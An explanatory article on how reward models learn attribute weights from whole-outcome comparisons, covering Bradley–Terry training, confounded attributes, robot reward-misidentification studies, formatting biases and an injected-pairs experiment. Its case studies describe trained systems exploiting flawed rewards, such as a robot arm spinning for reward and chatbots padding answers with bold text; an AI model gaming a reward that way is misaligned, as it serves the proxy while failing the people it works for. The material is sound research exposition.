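# Inferring preferences over single attributes from comparisons of whole outcomes in reward modelling

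## What a choice between two outcomes tells a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns a number, the reward, to an outcome, which is something an AI system has produced, such as a chatbot's answer, an image, or a robot's movement from start to finish. Developers use reward models when they cannot write down a formula for what they want. For example, nobody has an equation for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers helps more. Developers collect such choices, fit a reward model to them, and then train the AI system to produce outcomes with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

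Attributes are properties that can vary from one outcome to the next. An answer, for example, can be correct or wrong, long or short, polite or curt. Two answers to the same question usually differ in several attributes at once, which makes a choice between them a bundled comparison. The choice does not show which attribute settled it, or how much of one attribute the rater would give up to get more of another. But the reward model must score combinations of attributes that no rater saw, and its scores will be right only if it values each attribute roughly as the rater does.

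### How raters choose

The method took its modern form in simulated robotics and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips, each lasting one to two seconds. The contractors chose the better clip, rated the two equally good, or said they couldn't compare them. They took three to five seconds per pair on average. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula.

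OpenAI applied the idea to its InstructGPT language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, whose tasks included ranking several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

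Some interfaces let raters pick only a winner, while others offer a graded scale. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers mostly reduce these grades to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training. Meta's Llama 2 kept the strength of preference through an extra term in the training loss, but the Llama 3 team dropped the term after seeing diminishing improvements, according to Lambert's *Lecture 2*. The label "chosen" means only that the rater preferred that answer to the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

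The same lecture gives a typical pair of answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The first answer is more informative, more precise, more formal in tone and a few words longer, and any of these differences could be the reason the rater picked it.

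### Why developers ask for comparisons

A developer could instead ask each rater to score every answer from 1 to 5, but raters use such scales differently, and one person's 4 is another's 3. Comparisons avoid this problem because raters only have to put the answers in order. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores, though only "in some domains".

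In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts agreed more when they compared Chinese paintings in pairs than when they rated them. Fifteen experts judged 150 paintings, with five experts for each category of painting, and every expert did both tasks. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality judged. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found comparisons quicker and more consistent than ratings when people judged how well captions matched images, but it had only eight raters.

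These results support collecting judgements as comparisons. They are weaker evidence for comparisons that bundle several qualities, since Zhao's experts mostly judged one named quality at a time, such as brush technique or composition. Ratings also keep one advantage, an absolute scale. A comparison between two superb paintings can produce the same record as one between two dreadful paintings, so Zhao and colleagues had to anchor their scores with ratings on which the experts agreed.

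### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loss

To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the reward. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two outcomes A and B it reads:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the rater picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the rater picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Under the model, raters sometimes choose the outcome they value less, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

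The reward model itself is most often a language model with an added final layer that puts out a single number. Fitting it means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of that probability and flipping the sign gives the loss for one choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 when the model's reward for the chosen answer is 2 higher than for the rejected one, 0.69 when the rewards are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen answer's reward is 2 lower. Training lowers the average loss over all recorded pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

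The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it, and a reward of 3.1 means nothing by itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that the amount added can even differ between prompts, because raters compare answers to the same prompt.

The formula is also an assumption about people, and Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in the lecture. It implies that anyone who tends to choose A over B and B over C will also tend to choose A over C, but real raters sometimes don't. Christiano and colleagues adjusted it by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the data do not fit the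 formula, minimising the loss still finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the raters' real ones. Each pair of outcomes is weighted by how often it appears in the data, so a reward model is most accurate on the kinds of pairs that developers collected most.

Developers use the fitted reward model in place of the rater. In reinforcement learning, the AI system produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm trains the system to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, the system writes many answers to each prompt, and developers train it further on those with the highest scores. Best-of-N sampling skips the extra training and shows the user the highest-scoring of N answers. All three methods favour whatever the reward model scores highly, including things the rater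 never cared about.

### From whole outcomes to attributes

Nothing so far mentions attributes. To bring them in, suppose that the reward is a weighted sum, as Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, do in their work on learning from people's choices. Write a₁(A), a₂(A) and so on for the amounts of each attribute that outcome A has. Then:

r(A) = w₁a₁(A) + w₂a₂(A) + … + wₙaₙ(A)

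Each w is an attribute weight. It is the change in reward when that attribute goes up by one unit and the others stay fixed. This is a simplification, because a neural reward model contains no such list of weights and some preferences do not split into attributes at all, but it makes the difficulty easy to see. Subtract the reward of B from that of A:

r(A) − r(B) = w₁(a₁(A) − a₁(B)) + w₂(a₂(A) − a₂(B)) + … + wₙ(aₙ(A) − aₙ(B))

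The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between the two outcomes. If both have the same amount of an attribute, its term in that difference is zero, so its weight does not affect the predicted choice. A thousand choices between pairs of equally polite answers therefore contain no information about the weight on politeness. Lambert's *Lecture 8* gives an example in which a rater compares two answers to a question asking for the capital of France. One is just "Paris", and the other adds some history and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The rater prefers the longer answer, but both name the right city, so the choice is no evidence of how much the rater cares about getting the city right.

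A small example shows what happens when two attributes differ together. Suppose that each answer is either correct (1) or incorrect (0), and either detailed (1) or brief (0). The rater's true weights are 2 for correctness and 0 for detail, so every correct answer gets a reward of 2 and every incorrect answer gets 0. The rater picks a correct answer over an incorrect one 88% of the time. When both answers are correct, the rater picks a detailed answer over a brief one 50% of the time.

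Now the rater compares a correct, detailed answer with an incorrect, brief one, and chooses the correct, detailed answer. Both attributes differ by 1, so the difference in reward is the weight on correctness plus the weight on detail. Any two weights that add up to 2 give this choice the same probability:

| What the rater might care about | Weight on correctness | Weight on detail | Probability of this choice |
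|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (the truth) | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Detail only | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Correctness, with a dislike of detail | 3 | −1 | 88% |

The training loss is the same in all four rows, so this choice gives no reason to prefer the true weights to the others. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person gathering mushrooms. Choosing one mushroom over another shows that it is better, but not whether its colour, shape or weight made it so. People also want different things. A chef may want mushrooms that taste good and a collector may want exotic-looking ones, but on some pairs they would make the same choice. Whether more choices would show which attributes matter to a person depends on which other combinations of attributes appear in the data.

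### Unvalued attributes and wrong exchange rates

A reward model can make two kinds of error about attributes, which need to be treated separately because evidence that corrects one may not help correct the other.

The reward model can give weight to an attribute that the rater does not value, which in the example means any weight on detail other than 0. With a weight of 1 on correctness and 1 on detail, it scores a correct, brief answer and an incorrect, detailed answer the same, though the rater would choose the correct one 88% of the time. An AI system trained on that reward gains as much from padding a brief answer as from correcting a wrong one, and padding is often easier. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trace the error to spurious correlations, which arise when an attribute that has no influence on the rater's choices tends to appear alongside one that does.

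The other error concerns attributes that the rater does value. A reward model may correctly credit two such attributes and still get the exchange rate between them wrong, meaning how much of one makes up for losing a unit of the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention completeness and conciseness, which seldom occur together because a complete answer tends to need elaboration. Suppose a rater puts a weight of 2 on completeness and 1 on conciseness, each measured from 0 to 1. Most pairs will set a complete, wordy answer against an incomplete, concise one, with a difference in reward of 2 − 1 = 1. A reward model with weights of 5 and 4 gives the same difference, so it predicts those choices equally well.

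The two sets of weights rank answers differently once the AI system starts trimming them. Suppose an edit lowers completeness by 0.4 and raises conciseness by 0.6. The answer gets worse by the rater's weights (−0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2) but better by the reward model's (−2.0 + 2.4 = 0.4), so training will push the system towards such cuts. The error comes from the ratio of the completeness weight to the conciseness weight, which is 2 for the rater and 1.25 for the reward model. If the reward model had instead doubled both of the rater's weights, to 4 and 2, it would have overstated how consistently the rater chooses but ranked every answer correctly.

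A developer who learns that a rater doesn't care about detail can set the weight on detail to zero. But learning that a rater values both completeness and conciseness doesn't determine the weights on them, which could be 2 and 1 or 5 and 4, for example.

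## Why a reward model can credit the wrong attribute

### When two attributes always change together

One choice between a correct, detailed answer and an incorrect, brief one did not determine the weights on correctness and detail. If a developer collects 10,000 choices of this kind from the same rater and the correct answer wins about 8,800 times, the developer can work out quite precisely that the two weights add up to 2. But correctness and detail weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) still fit equally well, and a million more pairs would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

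Training still has to end at some set of weights, and which set it reaches depends on details of the procedure that have nothing to do with the rater. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, usually the sum of their squares, to keep a model from fitting noise. The sum of squares is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so the penalty favours the even split (and pulls the total slightly below 2). Even without a penalty, gradient descent, the step-by-step method that lowers the loss, ends at the even split if both weights start at zero, because each step changes them by the same amount.

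The even split depends on both attributes being scaled from 0 to 1. If detail ran from 0 to 3, the weights that fit the choices with the smallest sum of squares would be 0.2 for correctness and 0.6 for detail, and detail would account for 1.8 of the 2 units of reward. Something similar may well happen inside a neural reward model. The length of a text strongly affects the model's internal representation, while a wrong date may barely change it, so length is more likely to be credited.

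The three sets of weights give different results when the reward model compares a correct, brief answer with an incorrect, detailed one, because the difference in reward is then the weight on correctness minus the weight on detail.

| Weights (correctness, detail) | Correct, detailed chosen over incorrect, brief | Correct, brief chosen over incorrect, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the truth | 88% | 88% |
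| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

Which row a developer gets can depend on luck. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid worlds to provoke the error. In several of them, an agent walks to a goal square carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there has still water when it succeeds, so a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. On a task that also had lava to avoid, standard training gave a mean return of 8.70 and a standard deviation of 12.83 over five runs with different random seeds. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how many of the five runs learned the spurious goal.

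A larger model does not help either, nor does a prior belief about what raters value, unless that belief happens to be right. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for inattentive raters. In its model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward times an attention multiplier, plus a default, which is a lean towards one option regardless of reward. The 88% choice has log-odds of 2. It could come from full attention to a reward difference of 2 with no default, from half attention to the same difference with a default of 1, or from no attention with a default of 2. For any rewards a developer proposes, some set of defaults reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. A rater who skips the fact-checking and picks the longer answer can therefore produce the same data as a rater who values detail.

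### When they usually change together

Real attributes rarely move in perfect step. Some correct answers are brief, and some wrong ones go on for pages. Let r be the correlation, across pairs, between the difference in correctness and the difference in detail. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they always change together. A standard result for linear regression, which approximates the Bradley–Terry fit when the two rewards are close, then gives the uncertainty in each weight:

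variance of each weight = (its variance when r = 0) × 1 / (1 − r²)

The variance measures how much the estimate would vary if the developer collected a fresh dataset of the same size. The multiplier is 1.7 at a correlation of 0.63, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. So at 0.9, 10,000 comparisons estimate either weight about as precisely as 1,900 comparisons with uncorrelated attributes.

The errors in the two weights also tend to cancel, so if the weight on correctness is too low, the weight on detail is usually too high by a similar amount. In the same approximation, the variance of their sum is proportional to 2 / (1 + r) and the variance of their difference to 2 / (1 − r). As the correlation r rises from 0 to 0.9, the first value falls from 2 to 1.05 and the second rises from 2 to 20, so the developer can estimate the sum more precisely but the difference much less precisely. The sum matters when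 one answer is both more correct and more detailed than the other, while the difference matters when a correct, brief answer is compared with an incorrect, detailed one.

Only pairs in which one answer is more correct and the other is more detailed can separate the two attributes. On every other pair, any positive weights on correctness and detail favour the same answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the share of conflicting pairs as 1/2 − arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the attributes, assuming both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). That is 50% of pairs at a correlation of 0, about 28% at 0.63 and 14% at 0.9.

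More comparisons solve this problem as long as the correlation r is below 1. Four times the data halves the typical error in each weight, whatever the correlation, but the developer has to pay for many pairs that add little information.

### Attributes missing from the model

More data does not help when the reward model leaves out an attribute that the rater uses. Suppose the rater checks facts, but the questions are about tax law and the reward model is too weak to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It can still measure detail. If both attributes vary equally, the linear approximation gives the weight that it will end up with:

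fitted weight on detail = true weight on detail + r × true weight on correctness

The rater's true weights are 0 on detail and 2 on correctness. If the model leaves out correctness, detail acts as a stand-in for it, and the fitted weight on detail is 1.26 when the two attributes have a correlation of 0.63 and 1.8 when the correlation is 0.9. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A bigger dataset doesn't remove it, and at a correlation of 0.9 only makes the estimates cluster more tightly around 1.8. If the model includes both attributes, a high correlation makes the estimates vary widely, but they still center on the true value of 0.

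The bias can also lower a weight that should be high. Suppose a rater gives completeness a weight of 2 and conciseness a weight of 1, and the two attributes have a correlation of −0.6. A reward model that can measure only completeness will give it a weight of about 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.

If a developer adds every conceivable attribute to the model, each one that correlates with the others makes their weights less certain. Most reward models also don't start with a list of attributes. They have to extract the relevant ones from the text, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard as much harder than estimating the effects of known attributes.

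### Conditions for predicting new choices

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a framework from medical statistics to determine when existing choices are enough to train a good reward model. A drug trial tries to establish what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. In their version, the treatment is a prompt with its two answers, and the result is the rater's choice. A good reward model has to predict which answer a rater would have chosen from a pair the rater never saw. They prove that this prediction is possible under four conditions.

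Consistency means the recorded choice is the one the rater makes when shown that pair. An interface bug that swapped the two answers after the click would violate consistency.

Confounding is absent when nothing outside the records influences both which pairs raters see and how they choose. This condition often fails when users write their own prompts. Medical experts ask about niche topics, so they get answers full of jargon, and they also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices may credit jargon in every medical answer, even though a layperson would have marked the same answer down for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show a similar problem with two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness.

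Sufficiency means that the attributes in the model capture everything about the text that affects the reward. The tax-law example broke this condition.

Overlap means that the data contain all combinations of attributes, including those that rarely occur together. The combinations must also include the type of prompt, because the value of an attribute can depend on it. People generally want a summary to be more concise than a story, so a reward model trained on choices between summaries may give conciseness the wrong weight in stories. If answers to work questions are nearly always formal, the data contain almost no evidence of how raters would judge an informal one.

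Almost every answer is unique, so the texts themselves can't be expected to overlap. Overlap in attributes is more achievable, but ten yes-or-no attributes still give 1,024 combinations and more than half a million pairs of combinations. If all four conditions hold, the expected choice between two new answers equals the average choice in the data between answers with the same attributes.

A weighted sum needs far less than this. Its weights can be recovered if no attribute's difference is always a fixed mixture of the others' differences. The requirement is weaker because of the assumption that a unit of detail adds the same reward to a correct answer as to an incorrect one. The choices provide no test of that assumption for combinations missing from the data.

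The four conditions guarantee success, but they aren't necessary. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that weaker ones may be enough, particularly when the data come from several environments. A developer who has measured the attributes can check for missing combinations by counting, but counting won't reveal confounding or insufficient attributes, because both involve things that nobody recorded.

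### What correlation costs in practice

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several language models, to measure the effect of weak overlap. They took its scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, which have a correlation of 0.63 across the dataset. They simulated the rater with a formula that calculated each answer's reward, giving truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following a weight of 3/4. The simulated rater always chose the answer with the higher reward and broke ties at random.

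They drew four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each, in which the correlation between the two attribute differences was 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. On each set they trained a small neural network whose input was the language model Llama-3-8B's representations of the texts. The network was given the answers and the choices but not the scores, so it had to infer the two attributes from them. They then tested each network on new comparisons with the same correlation as its training set, and on a reversed set, with a correlation of −0.8, in which the more truthful answer always followed instructions less well.

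| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar comparisons | Accuracy on reversed comparisons | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

Between the top and bottom rows, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on similar comparisons and by 6.7 points on reversed comparisons, where it ended not far above chance.

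Correlation can't explain the 4.8-point gap in the top row, because that training set had none. The reversed test set contains only conflicting pairs, which are harder because the ratio of the weights decides them. Suppose an answer is 2 points more truthful than its rival but 1 point worse at following instructions. It loses under the true weights (0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25) but wins under equal weights (1 − 0.5 = 0.5). About half of the gap in the bottom row therefore exists without any correlation, so the fall within the reversed column better measures the effect of correlation.

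The experiment is a limited guide to full-scale reward models. The network was small, and the researchers did not adjust the underlying language model. Even in the best case, the network predicted fewer than 70% of the choices of a rater who was completely consistent except on ties. Every training set also contained some conflicting pairs, so the experiment tested the effect of having little evidence rather than none.

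### Why held-out accuracy misses the error

Developers usually judge a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons from the same source that it predicts correctly. Those comparisons have the same correlations as the training data, so relying on the correlations seldom lowers a model's accuracy. In the running example, suppose the correct answer is the more detailed one in 99% of pairs and the briefer one in the other 1%. A reward model with the true weights predicts 88.1% of the rater's choices. A reward model with all its weight on detail still predicts 87.3%, even though it scores the incorrect answer higher in all the unusual pairs.

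Pukdee and colleagues show that training weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so their result guarantees nothing about kinds of pairs that never appear.

An AI system in training soon produces such pairs. With weights of 1 and 1, adding detail to an answer raises its reward as much as making it correct, so incorrect, detailed answers become common. If the system learns to write answers with three times as much detail as any in the training data, a linear reward model gives an incorrect one a reward of 3, which is more than the 2 it gave the best answers in the original data, which were both correct and detailed.

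*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) summarises earlier research on such failures as finding that high accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily lead to well-aligned behaviour. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests whether its scores predict results after training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low scores were associated with poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different language model than the one being trained, or had learned from a different mix of prompts. When the starting models differed, even the top-scoring reward models often brought no improvement. This fits the argument about unfamiliar answers, but such a mismatch changes many things at once, and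 the experiment does not isolate any single attribute.

### Robots that learned the wrong reward

Simulated robots allow a sharper test, because the experimenter knows the true reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used them in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, which they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. The tasks were to touch a target with a jointed arm (Reacher), bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and scratch an itch on a person's arm. In the main experiment, a program made the choices by comparing true rewards, so the choices were never wrong.

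Tien and colleagues recorded 324 movements from a well-trained robot that took random actions between 0% and 100% of the time. They compared each movement with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, trained a new robot on that reward model for a million steps, and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate after training on the learned reward | Success rate after training on the true reward |
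|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The reward models were at fault. In Reacher, the learned reward was 45.0 for the failing robot and 3.4 for the successful one, so the failing robot had done exactly what it was trained to do. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.06 to 0.60 in the feeding task, but only from 0.04 to 0.10 in Reacher. The 52,326 comparisons all involve the same 324 movements, so their number overstates how much data there was.

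One of the inputs to the feeding robot's reward model was the position of the spoon minus the position of the mouth, which is negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward depends on the distance between them, which is the absolute value of that number. In most of the recorded movements the spoon approached from the front, so the number rose towards 0 as the spoon got closer, and the reward model learned that higher was better. At +10 the spoon is as far from the mouth as it was at −10, but the learned reward is higher than at the mouth itself, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. This is an overlap failure within a single attribute, because the rater does care where the spoon is, but the data contained too few positions behind the head to show how the rater's preference depends on it.

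In Reacher, the reward model credited an attribute that the rater did not value. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and how much force the arm uses, but the reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds. In the recorded movements, speed correlated slightly with reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The new robot folded its arm and spun at speeds far outside the training data, where even a small weight produced a large reward.

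Tien and colleagues then removed these distractor features, which had no influence on the true reward. In Reacher, performance improved greatly, and it fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors they left in. Accuracy on unseen comparisons also rose a little, so the data contained some evidence against the distractors. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input was one the true reward depended on. This method also requires knowing which attributes are unvalued, which is easy for a robot arm with a known reward and much harder for a chatbot.

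Leaving out an attribute that does matter was worse. In another version of the feeding task, the reward model had no information about the food, and the robot succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had all the inputs. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. The reward model had put too much weight on the inputs it had, including an irrelevant joint angle. Omitted-variable bias would produce this pattern. The task was still feasible, since a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, also without seeing the food.

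Other changes to the set-up also show that held-out accuracy is a poor guide to how well a robot trained on the learned reward will perform. When Tien and colleagues made the simulated rater choose with some randomness, or skip pairs in which both movements were poor, test accuracy was as high as with a perfect rater or higher, but the resulting robots performed far worse. In one experiment, a larger network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the recorded movements, but less closely on the movements the robot made while training on the learned reward.

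Two seemingly obvious remedies did not work here. Penalising the robot for straying from the recorded movements made performance worse. The researchers also tried collecting new comparisons as the robot learned, adding comparisons that involved ten new movements in each of 50 rounds, but the robot still performed poorly while test error stayed low. They call this experiment preliminary. The result is surprising because the new comparisons included the robot's own strange movements, and it may not carry over to other ways of choosing pairs.

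The learned reward did broadly agree with the true one in Half Cheetah, a task in which a simulated animal has to run, when there were 7,140 comparisons or more. The true reward in that task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the reward model's inputs. Itch scratching is much more complex, because the robot has to touch the right place with limited force and move between one contact and the next. Success rose sharply only when the researchers gave the reward model an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched the itch.

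### Lists, bold text and emojis

A chatbot's reward model may well credit formatting by mistake, because formatting is easy to detect, easy to produce, and often accompanies careful answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formats in existing datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge two anonymous chatbots, bold text appeared in 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the others. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others. The gap for bold text was wider in a collection of nearly 170,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, where it appeared in 42.8% of the preferred answers and 16.8% of the others.

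These counts also come from comparisons of whole answers, and the answers with bold text may simply have been better. So Zhang and colleagues removed each format from answers that had it and had seven automated judges compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per format. A judge unaffected by the format should choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

| Judge | Bold text | Lists | Emojis |
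|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

This argument concerns Bradley–Terry reward models, such as FsfairX and OffsetBias; the other models judge in different ways. The results for FsfairX broadly follow its training data, in which bold text and lists were more common among preferred answers and emojis less common. OffsetBias is FsfairX trained further on data that other researchers designed to remove several biases, but not these. The further training reduced the bias towards bold text but increased the bias towards lists, so correcting some biases did not prevent others.

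Whether a preference for formatting counts as error depends on the readers. Lists and bold text can make an answer easier to follow, and people may reasonably prefer the formatted version when the words are the same. Choosing an answer with worse content because of its formatting is harder to defend. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which bold text led GPT-4 to do this, though they present these as examples and don't say how common they are.

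They also tested how much data it takes to create a bias. They removed every UltraFeedback comparison in which an answer contained bold text or a list, then trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the bold version 57.5% of the time and the version with a list 51.0% of the time. With 200 pairs per format, this is weak evidence of a leftover bias toward bold text and no evidence of one toward lists. They then added a few pairs in which the answers differed only in that the preferred one had the format.

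| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold version chosen | Version with a list chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

(Each column comes from separate reward models, to which the researchers added only that format.)

The added pairs made up less than 1% of the data but had a large effect, and the identification argument suggests why. The filtered data contained no bold text, so the added pairs were the only evidence about its weight, and the rest of the data could not lower it. In each added pair, the bold answer was preferred and the two answers were otherwise the same, so no other attribute could explain the choice. A real dataset with a few thousand bold answers, most of them preferred, could have a similar effect by accident.

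Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with these reward models. One method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The language model generated five answers to each prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. The starting model, a version of Llama 3, already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither format. The effect was larger with PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, where the language model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score and could repeat whatever had scored well in the previous round.

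A standard benchmark would not have detected this preference for formatting. RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, contains few pairs in which only one answer has bold text or a list, and Zhang and colleagues removed even those before using it. An ordinary reward model from their experiments scored 98.3% on the benchmark's chat questions. When two answers differed only in formatting, the same model chose the one with bold text 89.0% of the time and the one with a list 92.5% of the time.

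Starting with GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced this to a reward signal for the chatbot's "Nerdy" personality. The signal was supposed to identify good answers, but it also favoured creature metaphors. That personality wrote 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins even more often. The case shows that an unvalued attribute can earn reward, but not that comparisons of whole outcomes were the cause, because the faulty signal may not have come from pairwise comparisons.

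When an attribute is common, filtering it out removes much of the training data. Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data when they deleted every comparison that contained bold text or a list. The new reward model was close to neutral on both formats, but its RewardBench scores fell from 98.3% to 92.2% on chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety. Many of the deleted comparisons had also contained evidence about the quality of the answers.

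## Estimating attribute effects from choices between whole outcomes

Developers can estimate how strongly each attribute influenced the choices instead of deleting every comparison that contains a suspect attribute. They usually do this with logistic regression. The same method fits a Bradley–Terry reward model, but that model learns the attributes from the text, whereas here the developer supplies them.

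### The regression step by step

The developer starts by listing attributes and giving every answer a value on each one. A program can count words or bullet points, but judging whether an answer is polite takes a person or, usually in large datasets, a language model.

The next step is to subtract answer B's values from answer A's. If A is correct and brief while B is incorrect and detailed, the pair becomes (1, −1). The developer then finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under this formula:

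P(A chosen over B) = σ(α + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

Each d is the difference in one attribute, and each w is that attribute's estimated weight, or coefficient. If A is always the answer on the left of the screen, α reflects any tendency to choose the left answer.

With two yes-or-no attributes, we can do the calculation by hand. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, each between a correct answer and an incorrect one. In 900 of them, the correct answer is also the more detailed one, and it wins 88% of the time, for log-odds of 2. In the other 100, the correct answer is the less detailed one, and it wins 73% of the time, for log-odds of 1. The weights of correctness and detail therefore add up to 2 and differ by 1, so they are 1.5 and 0.5. Each has a margin of error of about ±0.25, most of which comes from the smaller group.

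A weight of 0.5 on detail means that the rater would choose the more detailed of two equally correct answers 62% of the time. The data contain no such pair, so this prediction assumes that the reward is a weighted sum.

The meaning of the 0.5 also depends on why some answers were detailed. If an experimenter tossed a coin to decide which answers would be detailed, those answers would be no more accurate, polite or readable on average than the brief ones, so the preference for them would be an effect of the detail. If a language model wrote the answers as it liked, the detailed ones may also have had other advantages that nobody listed, and the 0.5 would include their effect.

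### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers have used conjoint analysis since the early 1970s. They invent products by combining attributes such as brand, size and price, and ask people to choose between them or rate them. The value that each attribute level adds to the product is its part-worth. For a yes-or-no attribute, the part-worth is the same as the attribute weight.

If price is one of the attributes, researchers can convert part-worths into money. If next-day delivery has a part-worth of 0.6 and each extra dollar has one of −0.02, next-day delivery is worth 30 dollars to the buyer. According to the textbook chapter *Preference Measurement*, such ratios are often more stable across people than the part-worths themselves. A buyer who chooses more consistently has larger part-worths for everything, including price, so the difference cancels out in the ratio. The chapter also warns that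 an attribute can seem more important just because the researcher split it into more levels.

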